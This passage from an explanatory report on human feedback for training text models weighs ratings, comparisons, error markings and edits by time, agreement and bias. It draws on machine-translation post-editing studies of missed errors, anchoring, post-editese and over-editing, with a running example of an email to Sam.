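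Ratings did train a more accurate reward model than comparisons. Its rankings of unseen translations had a correlation of 0.22 with measured quality, against 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons. The researchers then used each reward model to train the translation system and measured the results with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Ratings raised the score from 27.0 to 28.1, and comparisons raised it to 27.8. Human inconsistency can't be the whole reason for the gap, because ratings led by even more when a computer supplied the feedback without human noise (correlations of 0.26 and 0.13).

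### Corrections and error markings

The same group at Heidelberg University later asked how much time people save by marking errors instead of correcting them. Kreutzer and colleagues gave each of ten participants 300 sentences from English TED talks, machine-translated into German. Participants corrected the first 100, marked errors in the next 100, and chose either method for each of the last 100.

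Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Correcting also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The extra time was an estimated 42 seconds in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people, talks and sentence lengths. Together, these figures imply about 10 seconds for a marking and 52 for a correction, which is rough because it combines a plain average with a model estimate. Everyone corrected before they marked, so practice may partly explain why marking was faster.

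The paper concludes that marking took "several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) less effort, but its figures show a less than tenfold reduction in time and a slightly more than tenfold reduction in clicks and keystrokes.

When participants could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 62% of the time. They received a flat €100, so marking raised their hourly pay. Even so, six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Their most common policy was to correct when words were missing or out of order, and to mark when a single word was wrong and they would have had to look up or work out a replacement.

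Corrections were also more consistent:

| | Corrections | Markings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Alpha for each person with themselves | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Sentences left untouched | 0.29% | 26.2% |

The 0.54 for editing and the 0.24 for comparisons measure different kinds of agreement, so they don't show that people agree far more when they edit. For corrections and markings, the researchers reduced each annotation to one number, the share of the sentence's words that the person changed or marked. If one editor changes the first three words of a twelve-word sentence and another changes the last three, this measure counts them as agreeing perfectly, because both changed a quarter of the words. An alpha for comparisons depends on whether people picked the same winner. The correction and marking figures also rest on only 15 repeated sentences.

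The task itself affects how many sentences people leave untouched. People working on similar translations left 273 of 1,042 sentences untouched when marking and 3 of 1,035 when correcting, so some of the corrections may have been unnecessary.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation system on each kind of feedback. For corrections, they used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For markings, they raised the probability of the unmarked words and lowered that of the marked ones. They also trained a system on a fifth of the corrections, a subset that took about as long to collect as all the markings.

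| Training data | TER (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

METEOR is another measure of similarity to a reference translation. For the same number of sentences, training on corrections did better than training on markings only on METEOR. For the same effort, markings did better on TER and BLEU and equally well on METEOR. Three bilingual judges also compared 120 translations from each system with the original system's output. They rated about 65% at least as good after training on corrections and 64% after training on markings.

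These gains are all small, and a further test suggests that the precise locations of the edits and marks contributed little to them. When the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words people had changed or marked, the results were almost as good. They suspect that scoring against reference translations hides some of the difference between methods, since a good edit can move a translation away from the reference wording.

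They also plotted quality against total annotation time, and found that markings gave better quality for the same time after about 5.5 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the 10-second estimate, because their largest sample for this test had 875 sentences, which would take less than two and a half hours to mark at 10 seconds each. The ratio of five is probably more reliable than the number of seconds.

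### Editing a draft or starting from scratch

Someone who doesn't like a draft can also ignore it and write the text themselves, which gives the model a demonstration instead of an edit. Translation studies have often measured how much time people save by editing a draft rather than starting from scratch, with surprisingly different results.

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), 15 professional translators translated 99 English passages into Czech. The passages came from news stories, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. The translators either worked from scratch or revised a draft, which was the output of one of 13 machine translation systems or a human translation that they couldn't tell from the machine ones. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, and revising the human translation took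 3.2. Revising machine drafts took 4.1 to 8.3 seconds per word on average, depending on the system, and was faster than translating from scratch for seven systems and slower for six.

Draft quality, at least as measured by BLEU, explained little of this. The systems whose output was fastest and slowest to edit had nearly the same BLEU scores, 36.4 and 35.7. Across all 13 systems, each extra BLEU point was associated with slightly more editing time, but among the best eight it was associated with half a second less per word. An earlier study found that editing time fell steadily by 0.16 seconds per word for each point, but it used older systems whose output the researchers had deliberately made worse.

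Some of the spread probably comes from the editors. Only one person worked on each combination of document and system, so a slow translator could make a good system look bad. The results also depend on how the researchers treated long pauses, which they capped at 10 seconds per word. Editors may sometimes have been slow because they were careful. When a second group of professionals reviewed the final texts, they found the mildest errors in those from one of the slowest systems, which took 8.0 seconds per word. Those texts scored 0.28 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.61 for the texts written from scratch.

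Drafts saved time more reliably in Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022), in *DivEMT*. They had 18 professionals translate the same 112 short English documents into six languages, with three translators per language. Each document got one translation from scratch, one that started from Google Translate's output, and one that started from the output of mBART-50, a weaker system. The table gives the median number of source words translated per minute, with the median speed-up in brackets. (The researchers calculated the speed-ups separately, so they don't exactly match the speeds.)

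| Language | From scratch | Google Translate draft | mBART-50 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 (+119%) | 21.7 (+61%) |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 (+96%) | 15.6 (+95%) |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 (+84%) | 16.3 (+10%) |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 (+71%) | 9.8 (+14%) |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 (+34%) | 21.0 (+12%) |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 (+32%) | 11.1 (+23%) |

A large difference in draft quality did matter here. In Arabic, the better drafts sped translators up by 84% and the weaker ones by only 10%. This doesn't contradict the findings of Zouhar and colleagues, because most of the systems they tested were close in quality. All 18 translators worked faster with the drafts, but four thought the drafts had slowed them down. Sarti and colleagues suggest that people remember the worst drafts best. They didn't check the quality of the finished translations, so the translators may have gained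 some of the speed by sacrificing quality.

In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), highlighting likely errors in a draft did not make editors faster overall, even when the highlights marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The study had 24 professionals edit biomedical abstracts and social media posts in Italian or Dutch. Some of them saw highlights and others saw plain drafts. Speed depended more on the individual editor, and those who were fast in a warm-up task stayed fast whatever they saw.

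Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with the highlights as without them, while translators into Dutch changed about a third less. Each version of the task had only three translators per language, so these differences may partly reflect who was in each group. Still, they suggest that the size of an edit depends on the editor and the software as well as the draft.

### How long comparisons take

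Choosing between two outputs takes one click, but the annotator has to read both first. Developers often ask for more than the choice. *Command A* (2025), a language model developer's report, describes a fairly typical procedure in which annotators score each output from 1 to 5, optionally label common failures, and then say which output is better and whether it is much or only slightly better.

For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items from a dataset about helpfulness and 100 from one about harmlessness. Each judgment took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding idle pauses over 30 seconds. Explaining their reasons aloud took the same people about five more minutes per item. Long texts take much longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), ranking two long answers to a deliberately hard question took 419 seconds, and marking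 passages as well increased this to only 455 seconds.

Comparisons are sometimes quicker than ratings. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds to choose between paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. But in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), where eight people matched captions to images, comparing was not significantly faster than rating, which took about 10 seconds. Much of that time was spent reading the captions. Comparing seems to reduce the time spent deciding but not the time spent reading, so it probably saves less time on long texts than on paintings. A program may also need more comparisons than ratings. The painting study estimated that rating 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours and comparing them would take 15, with five comparisons per painting. Ten comparisons per painting would take 30 hours.

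### How consistent comparisons are, and what biases them

More recent agreement figures also come from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways: marking and classifying errors in one translation at a time, doing the same with two translations side by side, or just choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each document in all three ways. To compare the results, the researchers converted the error markings into a verdict on which translation was better, or a tie.

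| Alpha between annotators | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors, two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

These figures, unlike the alphas for corrections, can be compared directly. Simple choices were about as consistent as separate markings, and side-by-side marking was the most consistent. Side-by-side marking also made people more likely to treat an error the same way when it appeared in both translations, raising the rate from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English. Song and colleagues estimate that simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. They deliberately chose systems of similar quality, so agreement would probably be higher for pairs with an obvious winner. All these figures are for translations,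 and agreement may be higher or lower for chatbot replies, where tastes can differ more.

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every annotator prefers longer answers, alpha goes up, because they all make the same mistake.

Length is the hardest such bias to remove because a response's length and content usually change together. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which mainly tests AI models as judges, mentions that its Hindi annotators favoured longer responses especially often, but this doesn't prove bias, since a longer response may also be more complete. A confident tone could also sway annotators who can't check the facts.

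The order of the outputs is easier to deal with because developers can shuffle it, as the procedure in *Command A* does. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people who saw responses in random order chose the second one almost exactly half the time, while one of the AI judges chose it more than 60% of the time. This suggests that people had no strong overall preference for either position, though individuals might have. Shuffling turns any remaining position preference into random error, which more data can average out. It doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, because moving an answer doesn't change its length.

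Paid editors may have the opposite bias. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected edits to chatbot replies and set aside those where editors followed their own opinions instead of the feedback they were supposed to use. Those edits shortened the replies by 122 characters on average, while good edits to the same replies lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors were tempted to delete because deleting is easier than writing.

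### What an hour buys

The last row is a rough estimate of the time needed to edit an average reply in the HelpSteer3 editing data, which had 1,643 characters, or about 270 words of English. It assumes that people edit such a reply at the speeds translators reached with Google Translate's drafts.

| Task | Time for each | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in a translated sentence | about 10 seconds | 360 |
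| Correct a translated sentence | about 52 seconds | 69 |
| Compare two chatbot replies | 57 seconds | 63 |
| Compare two long replies to a hard question | 419 seconds | 9 |
| Edit a 270-word reply | 9 to 22 minutes | 3 to 6 |

Correcting a single sentence takes about as long as comparing two chatbot replies. Text length therefore matters at least as much as the kind of feedback, and a claim that comparisons are faster means little unless both tasks use similar texts.

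It also depends on how much each judgment teaches. Let $v$ be the useful information in one judgment, $t$ the time it takes and $w$ the annotator's hourly wage, with $e$ standing for edits and $c$ for comparisons. Edits are the better buy when

$$\frac{v_e}{w_e t_e} > \frac{v_c}{w_c t_c}$$

If a comparison of short texts takes 10 seconds, as with the captions, and a correction takes 52, then at equal wages a correction must provide as much information as about five comparisons to be worth paying for. In the earlier example of an email with three possible faults, only the faultless editor meets that standard. That editor's edit was worth nearly six comparisons by someone who makes occasional mistakes, while the middling editor's was worth about two and the careless editor's just over one.

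For long texts, either edits or comparisons could reveal more per minute. If comparing two replies takes 419 seconds, an edit that takes 9 to 22 minutes must reveal as much as 1.3 to 3.1 comparisons to match them for the time spent, which the average editor might manage. If comparing them takes only 57 seconds, the edit must reveal as much as 10 to 23 comparisons.

The calculation leaves out several things. A long reply may have more than three faults, so one edit could reveal more than the email example allows. Several comparisons about the same reply would overlap, so five of them wouldn't provide five times as much information as one. Unlike translators, people who edit an ordinary reply have no source text to check, so they may work faster.

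Quality control also changes how long each comparison takes. If there is a right answer and people's errors are independent, an alpha of 0.24 on a two-way choice means that each person is right about 75% of the time. A majority of three people would be right about 84% of the time, but an hour of work would then produce only 21 comparisons instead of 63. Majority voting makes sense only if everyone is judging the same thing, such as which translation is more accurate. Three strangers can't determine by vote how the woman likes to write to her friends.

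Edits are harder to pool because three people who edit the same draft produce three different texts. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling opinions before anyone edited. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each reply, and a separate editor worked from the three pieces of feedback that agreed most on how helpful the reply was. Each edit therefore took work from at least four people.

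### Edits that people make anyway

All of this applies to people who are paid to edit. The woman changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" so that Sam won't turn up on the wrong day, and she would do it whether or not anybody recorded it, so the developer doesn't pay for her time. The developer still has to store the edits, get permission to use them and work out what they mean, but none of that requires annotators' time.

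Ordinary use rarely produces comparisons. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence point out that users normally see one output and can't be expected to judge many alternatives. They suggest recording corrections as a sign that something was wrong, and treating text that the user copies or shares unchanged as a sign that it was acceptable. A developer could show two replies and ask which is better, but that gives users extra reading they didn't ask for.

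Free feedback can also be of little use. The 2018 rating study describes an earlier attempt to improve a shopping site's translations using 148,000 star ratings from its users. The results were disappointing, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. Users can give star ratings carelessly without any consequences for themselves. Someone who edits an email before sending it has more reason to get it right, although she may still be in a hurry.

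Paid edits also reflect the editor's instructions, as post-editing does. For *Beemo* (2024), 25 experienced editors, paid about $20 an hour on average, improved texts by language models, and the guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of each one. An editor who changed 30% of a text may have done so more because of the guidelines than because the text needed it. Wang and colleagues left out replies that most annotators had called perfectly helpful or not helpful at all, because the first kind needed no editing and the second needed a complete rewrite. Their data therefore can't show how often people would have left a reply alone.

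Everyday edits have their own selection problem, because people edit only the drafts they think are worth fixing. If someone gives up on a draft and phones the recipient instead, the draft stays unedited, just as it would if they had liked it and sent it. A program can tell the two cases apart only if it also records whether the person sent the draft.

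## When editors leave flaws in place

The woman corrects the day in her email to Sam and sends it with everything else unchanged. She could have changed the rest, but leaving it doesn't necessarily mean she approves of "Dear Mr. Okafor" or the long apology. A program that treats unchanged text as approved would infer 28 endorsements from one typed word.

The conclusion follows only if she noticed every flaw, knew what to put in its place, and found each change worth the effort. Let $n$ be the chance that she notices a given flaw, $k$ the chance that she then knows a remedy, and $w$ the chance that she then thinks the remedy is worth making. She fixes the flaw with probability

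$$P(\text{fixed}) = n \cdot k \cdot w$$

If these chances are 80%, 90% and 70%, she fixes about half of the flaws. Suppose also that a fifth of the phrases in her drafts are flawed and that she never changes a good one. Then 11% of the phrases she leaves alone are flawed, compared with 20% of all the phrases in the drafts. Leaving a phrase alone is therefore some evidence that it is good, but much weaker evidence than approval.

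More data helps only if editors miss different flaws each time. If they keep missing the same kind, it will appear in text after text, and a program will learn that people like it.

### Errors that read well

In one of the TED talks that Kreutzer and colleagues used to compare correcting with marking, the speaker mentions cadnano, a program for designing DNA structures. The translation system wrote "Caboano", and the editor left it. The correct name was on the screen, in the English sentence, but "Caboano" looks fine to anyone who hasn't heard of the software.

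Kreutzer and colleagues call this a "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as people pass it on. Editors can miss a mistake in meaning if the sentence still reads well, especially when something more obvious nearby needs fixing.

A phrase may still contain the machine's mistake after the editor changes it. Another speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. The system applied "today" to when the speaker was looking. The editor improved the verb and changed "today" to "daily", which kept the error.

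Those examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often editors leave flaws in place. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) counted such cases in *BlAInded by Fluency*. They had GPT-5.0 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied vocabulary and natural French. They randomly assigned one of the two drafts to each of twelve master's students in translation, who had up to 110 minutes to edit it thoroughly. Two experienced translators had already agreed on a list of the errors in each draft.

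| | Plain draft | More natural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Share that students left alone | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Share that students fixed properly | 30.6% | 15.2% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 15 untouched errors per student for the plain draft and 17 for the more natural one, even though the more natural draft started with fewer errors. In one place, that draft said a war had shocked "public opinion" where the English had "European populations", and three of the six students didn't restore "European".

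The experiment used one text and students who had little practice at editing machine translation. The two drafts had different errors, and the ones in the better draft may have been harder to spot. But the share of missed errors in the plain draft matches an earlier study that Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite, in which students left about half the errors uncorrected. Unless someone made them read the source first, those students mostly polished the draft without checking it.

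If fluent prose does hide errors, silence becomes less informative as models write better, at least until their factual errors become rare too.

### Editors who know what the text should say

The woman knows when her lunch is and a hired editor doesn't, so she is better placed to catch the mistaken "Tuesday". Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested a similar difference. Three commercial systems translated abstracts of English papers on language technology into French. Sixteen researchers from that field and four people from a mixed group of translators, linguists, teachers and students then edited the translations.

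For the 24 drafts that both groups had edited, annotators gave each error 0, 1, 5 or 25 points according to its severity. A text's score was 100 minus its points per 100 words of the source.

| | Researchers | Translation group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the drafts | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Average score after editing | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| Draft errors left alone | 68 of 353 (19%) | 131 of 358 (37%) |
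| Draft errors changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Draft errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |

One system, eTranslation, produced much worse drafts than the other two. Those drafts were still fairly poor after editing by the translation group, who were outside the field, but the researchers' edited versions didn't seem to suffer.

The study encouraged researchers to edit translations of their own papers, so many of them knew what the text should say before they read it. This suggests that an unedited passage is stronger evidence of approval when the editor is the author than when the editor is a paid annotator, although the researchers still left a fifth of the errors uncorrected.

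Professional habit may also explain some of the untouched errors, since translators learn to change only what they must. Measured by edit rate, the translation group changed 7% to 11% of the text, depending on the system, while the researchers changed 14% to 24%. However, Minder and colleagues had only four people in the translation group, and all the critical errors left after editing came from a single text by one of them.

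### Stopping at the first acceptable version

An editor may see a flaw, know the remedy and still not bother. The edit model described earlier subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$, for each word changed. Here are some invented scores out of 10 for the email to Sam, with $\lambda$ at 0.2:

| Version | Edits | How well it suits her | Penalty | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft as it stands | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
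| Right day | 1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Right day and "Hi Sam" | 4 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Right day and no apology | 12 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Short rewrite | 27 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The rewrite suits her best by a wide margin, but it ranks fourth of the five versions after accounting for effort. If she considers all five, she corrects the day and the greeting and leaves the apology in.

She probably won't weigh all five. People often start with what they have and stop changing it once it's good enough, which economists call satisficing. If she accepts anything that scores at least 6 for suitability, she corrects the day and presses send. She never considers the greeting, even though changing it would have been worth the effort.

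In both cases she changes the draft less than her taste alone would dictate. This minimal-change bias varies with circumstances. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the rewrite would win with a net score of 6.8, against 6.6 for the version with the right day and "Hi Sam". The same woman might rewrite the email at a keyboard but make only small fixes on her phone. Without data on which device she used, a program would infer two different tastes from her edits.

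It is easier to stop editing early when a draft is already acceptable, and current models write many acceptable drafts. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 keen readers long openings from recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. Each opening came in two English translations, the published one and one by AI agents that no human had edited. After reading a machine version on its own, people were fairly or very willing to continue in 54% of cases, compared with 66% for the published versions. They correctly guessed which version was the machine's in only 17 of 30 cases.

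When the same readers compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgments. So a text can be good enough to keep reading, and presumably for a busy editor to leave alone, but still worse than what a professional would have written.

### How the draft shapes the wording

Editors often leave a flaw in place because a better version never occurs to them. The effort model covers only the case where the editor knows of a better version and decides it's too much work. Someone writing to a friend from scratch has to decide how to greet him, how much to explain and whether to apologize. If she starts from a draft, those choices are already made, and she may only ask herself whether each one is acceptable. The draft's influence is called anchoring or, in much of the translation literature, priming.

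The experiment with the French editorial gives unusually clean evidence of this because each student received one of the two drafts at random. Scourneau and De Faria Pires measured vocabulary with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio was 0.506 for the plain draft and 0.534 for the more natural one, a gap of 5.6%. After editing, the averages were 0.503 and 0.530, so the students had hardly changed the gap, which was now 5.5%.

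Random assignment should give the two groups similar tastes on average, though six people per group is very few. A program given only the finished texts would infer that one group liked a richer vocabulary.

By contrast, editing narrowed the gap in sentence structure. On a measure of how far the French sentences departed from the English ones, the drafts differed by 13% before editing and by 3% afterward, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The students apparently rebuilt sentences that sounded English but saw no reason to replace ordinary words.

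Translation researchers call the traces that a draft leaves in the finished text "post-editese". Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for them in three collections that contained both edited machine translations and translations from scratch. He used the type-token ratio again, and he also tested whether the word order was closer to the source language. To do this, he replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and calculated

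$$PP(T, LM_{\text{source}}) - PP(T, LM_{\text{target}})$$

Here $T$ is the translation, the two $LM$s are statistical models of typical part-of-speech sequences in each language, and $PP$ is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. A lower result means the translation is more like the source language. The table shows how far each kind of text scored below translations from scratch.

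| Texts | Vocabulary, edited | Vocabulary, raw machine output | Word order, edited | Word order, raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.1% | −2.9% | −13.8% | −33.7% |
| News, English to German | −1.8% | −3.6% | −11.3% | −32.3% |
| News, Spanish to German | −1.3% | −5.9% | −8.6% | −20.7% |
| Subtitles, English to German | −3.9% | −10.9% | −6.3% | −18.7% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −1.2% | −6.0% | −2.0% | −11.1% |
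| News, Chinese to English | −4.8% | −7.0% | −3.3% | −3.1% |

Edited translations had less varied vocabulary and more source-like word order in every row. Their share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, was also 0.5% to 4.3% smaller. In five of the six rows, their length was closer to the source's.

In the first five rows, editing removed between 30% and 81% of the vocabulary gap and between 59% and 82% of the word-order gap. The last row is excluded because its raw output came from a different system than the one whose drafts people edited. The editors moved most of the way toward what a translator would write unaided and then stopped, as the effort model predicts.

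But the comparisons have problems. Editors in the first five rows were asked to edit lightly, which gave them good reason to stay close to the draft. Volunteers, who weren't necessarily professionals, translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the editing. In the first three rows, the people translating from scratch worked from Czech originals, while the machines translated German, English or Spanish texts. The Chinese row avoids these problems, since professionals did both jobs and the editors were asked for full editing. Its vocabulary gap of 4.8% is the largest in the table.

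Other studies have found these traces in some texts and not in others:

- Toral cites a 2017 study in which neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell edited news translations from unaided ones.
- Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-editese?*, found traces mainly after light editing and in certain kinds of text.
- Castilho and Resende, in *Post-editese in Literary Translations*, found them in a Brazilian Portuguese version of the thriller *The Girl on the Train* but not in one of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.
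- Volkart and Bouillon (2023), in *Are post-editese features really universal?*, tested four proposed traces on two language pairs and three translation systems, and concluded that they depend heavily on both.
- Volkart and Bouillon, in *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, examined real English-to-French jobs and found that edited texts had poorer and less varied wording. The edited and unaided texts in that study were translations of different documents, which could account for some of the difference.

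Drafts probably do leave traces whose kind and size depend on the system, the languages and the brief, so a developer can't measure the effect once and subtract it everywhere.

Some of these traces aren't flaws. A manual, for example, should probably use the same word for the same part every time. Toral also reviews studies of what readers prefer, with differing results. For a software manual, 63% chose the unaided translation over the edited one. For short texts about a library, 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada chose an edited version and 42% the unaided one.

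### When the writing has to be inventive

Anchoring should do more harm where the best wording is far from the obvious one. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) tested this in *Creativity in translation* with a short story by Kurt Vonnegut that had no known Catalan or Dutch translation. For each language, two literary translators each translated half of the story from scratch and edited a machine draft of the other half. Five other literary translators then reviewed the complete versions without knowing how each was made.

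The researchers had marked 185 places in the story that called for invention, such as metaphors, puns and slang. The reviewers noted where a translation departed creatively from the original, and they also recorded errors and praised especially good solutions. The score combined all of these:

$$\text{creativity} = \left(\frac{\text{creative departures}}{\text{places that called for invention}} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{praise}}{\text{words in the story}}\right) \times 100$$

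Every reviewer's scores were highest for the unaided translation, lower for the edited one and lowest for the raw machine output. Because errors lower the score, the ranking doesn't show how much of the difference came from less inventive wording. The study also had only four translators, and its machine drafts were much more literal than a current model's would be. Still, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral cite four earlier studies, on translation into Turkish, German and Slovene, that found editing made literary translations less creative or weakened the translator's own voice.

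The translators felt that they worked faster with a draft but that it took more mental effort and more typing. An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* describes six professionals who translated literary English into Catalan more quickly with a draft but preferred working without one, because they felt less constrained. (*Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) reports this as earlier work by other researchers.)

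*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that people were only slightly more likely to revise more literal passages (correlation 0.03).

When a writer isn't translating, no source text fixes the content, so a draft can influence the message as well as the wording. If the woman had started with a blank page, she might have asked Sam about his new job. The draft didn't mention it, so she didn't think to ask, and a record of her edits couldn't show that the question was missing. Translation studies can't measure how often this happens, or whether a draft that argues for something changes the writer's opinion, because a translator isn't supposed to add opinions.

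### Making silence more informative

One response is to ask for a full rewrite. Traces were clearest after light editing, which suggests that a more demanding brief helps. It isn't a complete remedy, since people have usually read a draft before they rewrite it, and the students with the French editorial kept the draft's vocabulary even though they were told to edit fully.

People who write before seeing a draft avoid anchoring entirely, but they lose the time a draft saves. A compromise would be to ask them for a few notes first, such as "Thursday, short, friendly", and compare the finished email with those notes. If the email still began with "Dear Mr. Okafor", the mismatch with "friendly" would be a reason not to count the greeting as approved. The translation experiments compare writing with editing and don't test this compromise, so its value is unknown.

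A program can also highlight the words most likely to be wrong. Sarti and colleagues tested whether this helps editors by planting 13 serious errors in drafts. For one error, they removed a negation from a medical abstract, so that it reported significant differences where the original had found none. Editors who saw highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than editors who didn't. Yet most of them said the highlights hadn't helped them find anything they would otherwise have missed, and some had decided to ignore them.

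Highlights may also draw editors' attention away from the rest of the text. Dutch editors who saw highlights on words that other professionals had changed were 4.3 times as likely to change highlighted text as other text. Dutch editors who worked without highlights were only 2.6 times as likely to change those same places. So when the Dutch editors with highlights left an unhighlighted phrase unchanged, that may have been weaker evidence than usual that they found it acceptable. But among Italian editors the ratio was lower with highlights (4.6) than without (6.0), and each group had only three editors, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

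An automatic check of the finished text can miss what people notice. All the automatic measures that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including language models used as judges, scored the machine translations of the novels higher than the human ones that readers preferred.

### Flaws that several drafts share

Showing an editor several drafts gives her alternatives that might not have occurred to her. If one email says "Hi Sam" and another says "Dear Mr. Okafor", she is more likely to notice that the greeting is a choice. But this works only where the drafts differ. Minder and colleagues compared three systems and found that wrong prepositions were among the five most common errors for only one, and an unsuitable register for only one other. All three systems had two errors in their top five: choosing the wrong technical term and replacing a technical term with an ordinary word. Comparing their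 drafts would probably expose a wrong preposition more reliably than bad terminology.

Comparisons have the same weakness. Suppose a flaw appears in a share $p$ of a model's drafts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two drafts for the same prompt. If the first draft has the flaw, the chance that the second also has it is

$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

When a flaw appears in 30% of drafts ($p = 0.3$) and drafts are independent, a second draft has a 30% chance of sharing the first draft's flaw. The other 70% of the time, a comparison could reveal it. If the flaw comes from something the model consistently misunderstands, the correlation between drafts, $\rho$, might be 0.8, which raises the chance of a shared flaw to 86%. More samples from the same model would then mostly repeat the mistake.

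An editor who fixes only half of the flaws she encounters still has a 50% chance of fixing one that appears in every draft. Comparing the drafts could not reveal that flaw, because they all share it.

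## When editors change what was already good enough

While fixing the day in her email to Sam, the woman also changes "any inconvenience this may cause" to "any inconvenience caused". The new wording means the same thing and is no friendlier. A program that treats every changed word as a mistake would learn to avoid a good phrase.

Over-editing means changing text that was already acceptable. In a chapter of *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, edited by Koponen, Mossop and colleagues, Nitzke and Gros use the word for preferential changes to a translation by a machine or another person. People over-edit for at least four reasons. They may prefer other words. They may feel they haven't done their job if they change nothing. Fixing one word may force them to change its neighbours. And the terms of the job may reward some changes over others, whether or not the text needs them.

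### A sentence that needed one change

In one of the TED talks that Kreutzer and colleagues used, the speaker says, "It was a thick forest." The system translated this as "Es war ein dicker Wald", and the editor changed it to "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald". Kreutzer and colleagues give this as an example of over-editing, which they define as editing translations that are already adequate and fluent.

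Part of the edit was justified, though. "Dick" describes a thick book in German, but a thick forest is normally "dicht" (dense), which the reference translation also uses. The rest was unnecessary, because the editor replaced "Es war" ("It was") with a stiffer phrase that means the same. The new phrase takes a different grammatical case, so the editor also had to change "ein" to "einen" and the adjective's ending.

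"Es war ein dichter Wald" would have been enough, and it is only 1 edit away from the draft. The editor's version is 5 edits away, which raises the draft's edit rate from 20% to 71%. A program trained on this pair would learn something useful about describing forests, but it would also learn to prefer longer ways of saying "it was".

### How often edits are unnecessary

De Almeida (2013), in *Translating the post-editor*, studied how 18 people edited machine translations of the same 1,008 English words from software manuals, 8 of them working in French and 10 in Brazilian Portuguese. De Almeida classed a change as essential if the sentence would otherwise have been ungrammatical or would have added or lost information, and as preferential if the sentence would still have been correct, clear and accurate without it.

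Koponen and Salmi (2017) report in *Post-editing quality* that preferential changes made up 16% to 25% of the cases in that study, depending on the language. The cases include errors that editors missed or introduced, so preferential changes made up a somewhat larger share of the actual edits.

Individual editors differed much more than the two languages did. One French editor made 129 essential changes and 26 preferential ones. Another, working from the same drafts, made 109 essential changes and 95 preferential ones. The second editor also left more errors uncorrected (24 versus 18) and introduced more new ones (14 versus 10), so the extra preferential changes didn't reflect greater thoroughness. De Almeida had told everyone not to replace correct words with synonyms or reorder sentences for style.

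Koponen and Salmi looked at the question word by word. Five translation students edited a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word BBC page about how readers can send in material. Their instructions were to keep as much of the draft as possible and to change sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear.

| | Edits | Result was correct | Result had an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 397 | 377 | 20 |
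| Unnecessary | 271 | 235 | 36 |
| Partly necessary | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Unnecessary edits made up 40% of the total. The paper's abstract gives 34%, which leaves out the unnecessary edits that introduced an error. Thirteen percent of the unnecessary edits made correct text wrong.

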